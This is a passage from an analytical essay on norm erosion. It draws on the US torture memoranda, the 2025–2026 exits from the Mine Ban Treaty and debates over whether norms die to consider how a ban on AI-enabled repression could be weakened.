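In a secret memorandum of 1 August 2002, signed by Jay Bybee and written largely by his deputy John Yoo, the Justice Department held that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, "such as organ failure", or death. Mental suffering counted as torture only if it lasted for months or years. The memorandum also argued that Congress could not restrict how the president had enemy prisoners interrogated in wartime. A second memorandum of the same date approved ten techniques for one prisoner,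 Abu Zubaydah, including waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on a prisoner's face so that he feels he is drowning. Interrogators waterboarded him at least 83 times that month.

The CIA held its prisoners in secret prisons in countries such as Thailand, Poland and Romania. A Senate committee later counted 119 prisoners and found that at least 26 of them did not meet the government's own standard for detention. In November 2005 President George W. Bush said, "We do not torture." The same month, CIA officers destroyed 92 videotapes, some of which showed interrogations.

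The first memorandum reached the press in June 2004, weeks after news organizations published photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The Justice Department withdrew it and in December published a replacement that called torture abhorrent but stated in a footnote that the department's earlier conclusions about particular techniques still stood. In May 2005 new memoranda again approved waterboarding and other methods, even in combination, but these were secret, and a lawyer who read only the public document would have thought the government had restored the norm.

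Congress banned cruel treatment of prisoners in December 2005, and in 2006 the Supreme Court held that the minimum protections of the Geneva Conventions covered members of al-Qaeda. President Barack Obama limited all interrogators to the methods in the army's manual in January 2009, and Congress made that limit law in 2015. But a criminal investigation into the CIA's treatment of prisoners ended in 2012 without charges. This was partly because the Justice Department had decided not to prosecute officers who had relied in good faith on its legal advice, even though the government had since rejected the reasoning behind that advice.

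Foreign courts provided some accountability for the CIA's secret prisons. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Poland in 2014, and against Romania and Lithuania in 2018, for hosting them. No court could do the same to the United States, and the main organisers of the programme never stood trial.

Officials' secrecy and denials suggest that they still recognised the norm, but it limited what they could admit publicly much more than it protected prisoners. The 2016 poll cited by Jurkovich showed that the public also remained lenient towards torture. A later government that wanted to torture would have to get round a stronger statute than the one Bush faced. But its officials would know that, although courts had jailed some soldiers and a CIA contractor for abusing prisoners, nobody had gone to prison for approving or organising the CIA's programme.

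### The landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026

The American lawyers narrowed a prohibition while claiming to respect it. In 2025, five European governments openly gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, and each withdrawal took effect six months later. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, describes them as the largest number of departures from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

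All five governments argued that they could not do without a weapon that a likely attacker would use against them. They pointed to Russia, which borders each of them, had never joined the treaty, and was using mines on a large scale in its invasion of Ukraine.

Russia was already outside the treaty when all five countries joined, so its absence can't be the whole explanation. Finland and Poland hesitated over this problem for years before joining in 2012. Their estimate of the danger later changed. In a study for FOI, Sweden's defence research agency, Anna Savolainen found that political changes in Finland and the United States contributed to the Finnish decision, as did Finland's population and economy, but she gave most weight to a new assessment of Russian tactics, based on the war in Ukraine. Finnish planners had once thought that they could replace mines with other weapons, but they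 changed their minds after watching Russian infantry attacks there.

Having an armed neighbour is a reasonable argument for leaving the treaty, but it didn't compel any state to leave, since Norway also borders Russia and stayed. The ICBL (2025), which had campaigned for the treaty, replied that mines would endanger the people they were supposed to protect without solving the security problem. The danger to civilians is much better established than the military claim, which is open to dispute because minefields have slowed attackers on both sides in Ukraine.

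Ukraine could not immediately leave the Mine Ban Treaty, because a member that is at war when it gives notice remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it had instead "suspended" the treaty's operation, citing the general law of treaties. Mine Action Review, which monitors mine clearance, considers that statement to have no legal effect. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) recalled that governments had foreseen Ukraine's situation in the 1997 negotiations, when most of them rejected a proposal to allow mines in a conflict with a state outside the treaty. The ICBL warned that if members tolerated a suspension now, other governments could announce a temporary exit from the laws of war in order to violate them.

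The remaining members responded more firmly to Ukraine than to the five that left. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) records that they affirmed at their December 2025 meeting that no member may suspend the treaty. Austria, Belgium, Norway, Switzerland and Colombia had sent the UN formal objections to Ukraine's suspension. The members expressed only "regret" about the withdrawals and acknowledged that the five were exercising their sovereignty. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak. The members penalized neither Ukraine nor the five. Many of them are allies of the five, and several were arming Ukraine.

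The treaty still had support elsewhere. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) reported that at least 22 member states and more than 100 Nobel laureates had voiced concern about the withdrawals. On 1 December 2025, 159 UN members backed a resolution urging states outside the treaty to join, according to Cambodianess' *Cambodia Co-Drafts UN Resolution Urging Global Action on Anti-Personnel Mines*. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined that year. Lebanon joined in 2026 during a conflict on its territory, which NPA's *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) described as welcome proof that war is no excuse for using mines. The treaty had 166 members before the five left, and it now has 162.

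The departures have already had practical effects. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again. Finland intends to buy a million, which would roughly replace the stock it destroyed under the treaty. Overton (2026), in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades*, criticised the purchase for the risk to civilians. The norm has also lost some of its influence on the United States, which never joined the treaty but had used such mines only once since 1991. In December 2025 Hegseth ordered a new policy that would let American commanders use mines anywhere in the world, as long as these were designed to stop working after a time, although the treaty bans those mines too.

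Casualty figures are a poor measure of the damage done by the withdrawals. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, a five-year high, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the total to new use, production and acquisition. But Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both lay mines, and 1,602 in Syria, where civilians were returning to land contaminated in the civil war. Neither country belongs to the treaty, and together they account for about half the total. The first three withdrawals took effect only in the last week of December 2025, so they could hardly have affected that year's figures.

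The Ottawa Treaty has achieved a great deal that its members' departure can't undo. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) cites the campaigners' count of more than 55 million mines destroyed and 32 member states that have cleared all their known minefields. A ban on surveillance would leave less behind if it failed, because a government could reinstall a deleted face-matching program the same day, while a government that has destroyed its mines has to buy new ones, as Finland now does.

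### Whether norms die

Political scientists disagree about whether cases like these show that a norm is dying. In *Norm challenges and norm death*, Panke and Petersohn (2016) compared six cases in which challengers succeeded against a formerly strong norm. They argue that a challenge succeeds when the challengers are stronger than the norm's defenders. If the norm is precise and the wider situation is changing, governments then abandon it because nobody can reinterpret it to fit. If the norm is vague and the wider situation is stable, governments keep it but apply it to fewer cases.

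They also distinguish two ways of challenging a norm. When the norm is tied to an international organisation or ongoing negotiations, challengers usually try to renegotiate it. Otherwise, they stop complying.

In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz reject the idea of norm death almost entirely. They argue that scholars have declared norms dead because they looked at each one in isolation and relied too much on compliance as evidence. Most norms belong to a larger structure of related rules, which helps them recover after violations. A norm may become obsolete when the activity it governs disappears, another norm may replace it, or governments may modify it. Percy and Sandholtz accept that American practice after 2001 created exclusions from the norm against torture and narrowed the definition of torture, but not that it killed the norm.

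The two sides have also disagreed about submarines. In earlier work Panke and Petersohn treated the norm against unrestricted submarine warfare as dead. The trial of Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, partly supports each view. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal found that he had broken the 1936 protocol, so the judges still regarded it as law. But they did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the British and American navies had done similar things. The rule remained formally in force, although it had protected few of the sailors it was written for.

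The landmine case fits part of Panke and Petersohn's theory well. The treaty is very precise, since members promise never to use mines "under any circumstances", and eastern Europe's security changed abruptly in 2022. A vaguer treaty might have let Finland lay mines along its border and call them a permitted defensive measure. Because this treaty rules that out, Finland had to leave. Ukraine claimed flexibility that the treaty doesn't provide, and the other members refused to accept the claim.

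The theory also explains why the norm hasn't died worldwide, as long as the challengers are weaker than the defenders. They are clearly weaker in numbers, with five departures against 162 members, but not in military power, because Russia, China, India and the United States are all outside the treaty. Panke and Petersohn's account is most useful if one can tell in advance which side is stronger, and here that depends on how one measures strength. If more of Russia's neighbours leave, observers may be tempted to conclude that the challengers were stronger all along, but that reasoning would make the theory impossible to refute.

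Percy and Sandholtz could point out that the five governments explained themselves at length, promised to respect the rest of the laws of war and said they would keep supporting mine clearance. Even governments accused of breaking the rule appeal to it. In 2025, Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines that injured Thai soldiers. Cambodia denied it, and that December it helped draft the UN resolution urging other countries to join the ban.

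They are also right that compliance can be a misleading measure of a norm's strength. The five gave notice and waited six months, as the treaty requires, so they could leave without breaking it. A researcher who counted members' violations would have found none by Finland before its withdrawal took effect and it was free to buy mines. Counting violations can also overstate the damage to a norm. Yemen broke the treaty in 2011, but it later admitted this and remained a member.

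Their conclusion is only partly reassuring, because they define death as ceasing to exist in any form. By that definition, the landmine norm could survive even if every country that expected a war stockpiled a million mines. A norm that persists as an ideal may help later campaigners, as the failed declaration of 1899 helped the opponents of gas. But people who have to cross a minefield, or who are held in a secret prison, depend on whether governments comply now. It seems best to assess whether a norm survives as an ideal separately from whether governments comply with it, and to say that the landmine norm still holds in most of the world but no longer constrains governments that fear a Russian attack.

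### How a ban on AI-enabled repression could erode

Governments with an armed neighbour would have much less reason to leave a ban on AI-enabled repression than to leave the landmine treaty, because limiting their own police doesn't weaken their defence against a rival. They would be more likely to stay in the ban and weaken it.

Emergencies would give governments the best opportunity to weaken a ban. The main UN treaty on civil and political rights never allows torture, but it lets governments suspend the right to privacy in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. A ban that relied only on privacy could therefore lapse when a government most wanted to use its cameras. Governments can also quickly use emergency powers against people who have nothing to do with the emergency. France declared a state of emergency after terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris in November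 2015. Within two weeks, the authorities had put 24 climate activists under house arrest because officials expected trouble at a UN climate conference and the police were already stretched. The emergency lasted almost two years, and when it ended, Parliament put versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law.

Temporary surveillance can also become permanent without any emergency. Russia introduced an identity pass called the Fan ID for the football tournaments it hosted in 2017 and 2018. To enter a stadium, spectators needed both a ticket and a pass, which required passport details and a photograph that the authorities could check. Such a measure is easy to defend when hundreds of thousands of foreigners are arriving for a World Cup. But in December 2021, President Putin signed a law extending the Fan ID to domestic sport, and clubs in Russia's top football league began to require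 it in 2022. Organised supporters boycotted matches and attendance fell, but the government kept the system.

The Fan ID gives officials a verified name and photograph for everyone in the crowd. It isn't an AI system, but it makes face matching much more reliable. Officials can also refuse a pass to anyone they consider a threat to public order. Nobody had to repeal a prohibition to introduce these powers. The databases had already been funded for the World Cup and people were used to registering, so the government could extend the pass easily.

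A database can acquire new uses while the system itself hardly changes. Britain introduced identity cards in September 1939 for conscription, national security and rationing. Thirty-nine government agencies were using the records by 1950. That December a motorist, Clarence Willcock, refused to show a policeman his card. The judges who heard his appeal upheld the conviction but criticised the police for routinely demanding cards, and the government abolished the cards in February 1952. So governments can reverse this kind of growth, at least where someone can refuse in public and get a hearing. Willcock could refuse because the policeman had to ask for his card, but people have no similar moment to object when a camera identifies them.

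France has expanded its intelligence services' use of algorithms in the same way. A 2015 law allowed the services to run software over records of phone and internet connections to detect terrorist threats, as an experiment due to end in 2018. Parliament extended the experiment twice and made it permanent in July 2021. In July 2024 it also allowed the services to use the method against foreign interference, on trial until 2028. Parliament voted publicly on each step, and an independent commission reviews the algorithms, so this is not evidence of repression. But a government with fewer scruples could take the same steps, and many governments accuse their domestic critics of "foreign interference".

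Rivalry between states is most likely to weaken a surveillance ban in this way. China's surveillance of its citizens gives other governments no plausible reason to watch their own, but they can say that a hostile power is recruiting agents, spreading propaganda and paying for protests, and sometimes this will be true. They can also argue that their AI companies need police contracts to keep up with foreign competitors. Amodei's proposal leaves democracies free to use AI for national defence, so a government that wanted to escape a ban on domestic surveillance would have a strong incentive to describe monitoring its opponents as national defence.

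Redefinition is harder to see because it can happen in secret. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." After Snowden revealed that the agency was collecting their phone records, Clapper said he had understood "collection" to mean taking a book off the shelf and reading it, not merely having it in the library. He later apologised for the answer and said instead that he had been thinking of another programme. But his first explanation had a basis in Pentagon rules at the time, which counted information as "collected" only once an employee had received it for use.

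AI would make that definition far more useful to a government. Software could transcribe every conversation in a city, judge each speaker's loyalty and delete the recordings, and officials could say they had collected information only on the few hundred people whose names reached an analyst. The drafters of a ban could rule out this argument by stating that machine analysis counts as surveillance even if no human sees the result. But they could not foresee every such argument, just as the drafters of the torture convention did not foresee the organ-failure test.

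Drafters of a ban on AI-enabled repression face a dilemma under Panke and Petersohn's conditions. A vague ban on "mass surveillance" would be easy for governments to narrow. A precise ban, such as one on identifying people at peaceful assemblies, would be harder to narrow, but AI is changing so fast that the ban might soon be outdated, and governments might then drop it altogether. The strength of the challengers is also a greater problem here than with landmines, because if the United States and China both opposed a ban, its opponents would be stronger than its defenders.

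A precise ban still seems better because governments would find it harder to abandon in secret. When Finland left the landmine treaty, it had to notify the UN, give its reasons and wait six months, which gave other governments and campaigners time to try to change its mind. The torture memorandum, by contrast, stayed secret for almost two years. A ban on AI-enabled repression could require the same notice of withdrawal, set an expiry date for every exception and oblige governments to publish their legal interpretations of the ban. The US Congress adopted a limited version of the last requirement in 2015, when it told the government to publish the important rulings of its secret surveillance court as far as security allowed. Publication would let opponents challenge a new interpretation before the police had relied on it for years, though it would not stop a government that controlled its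 courts and newspapers.
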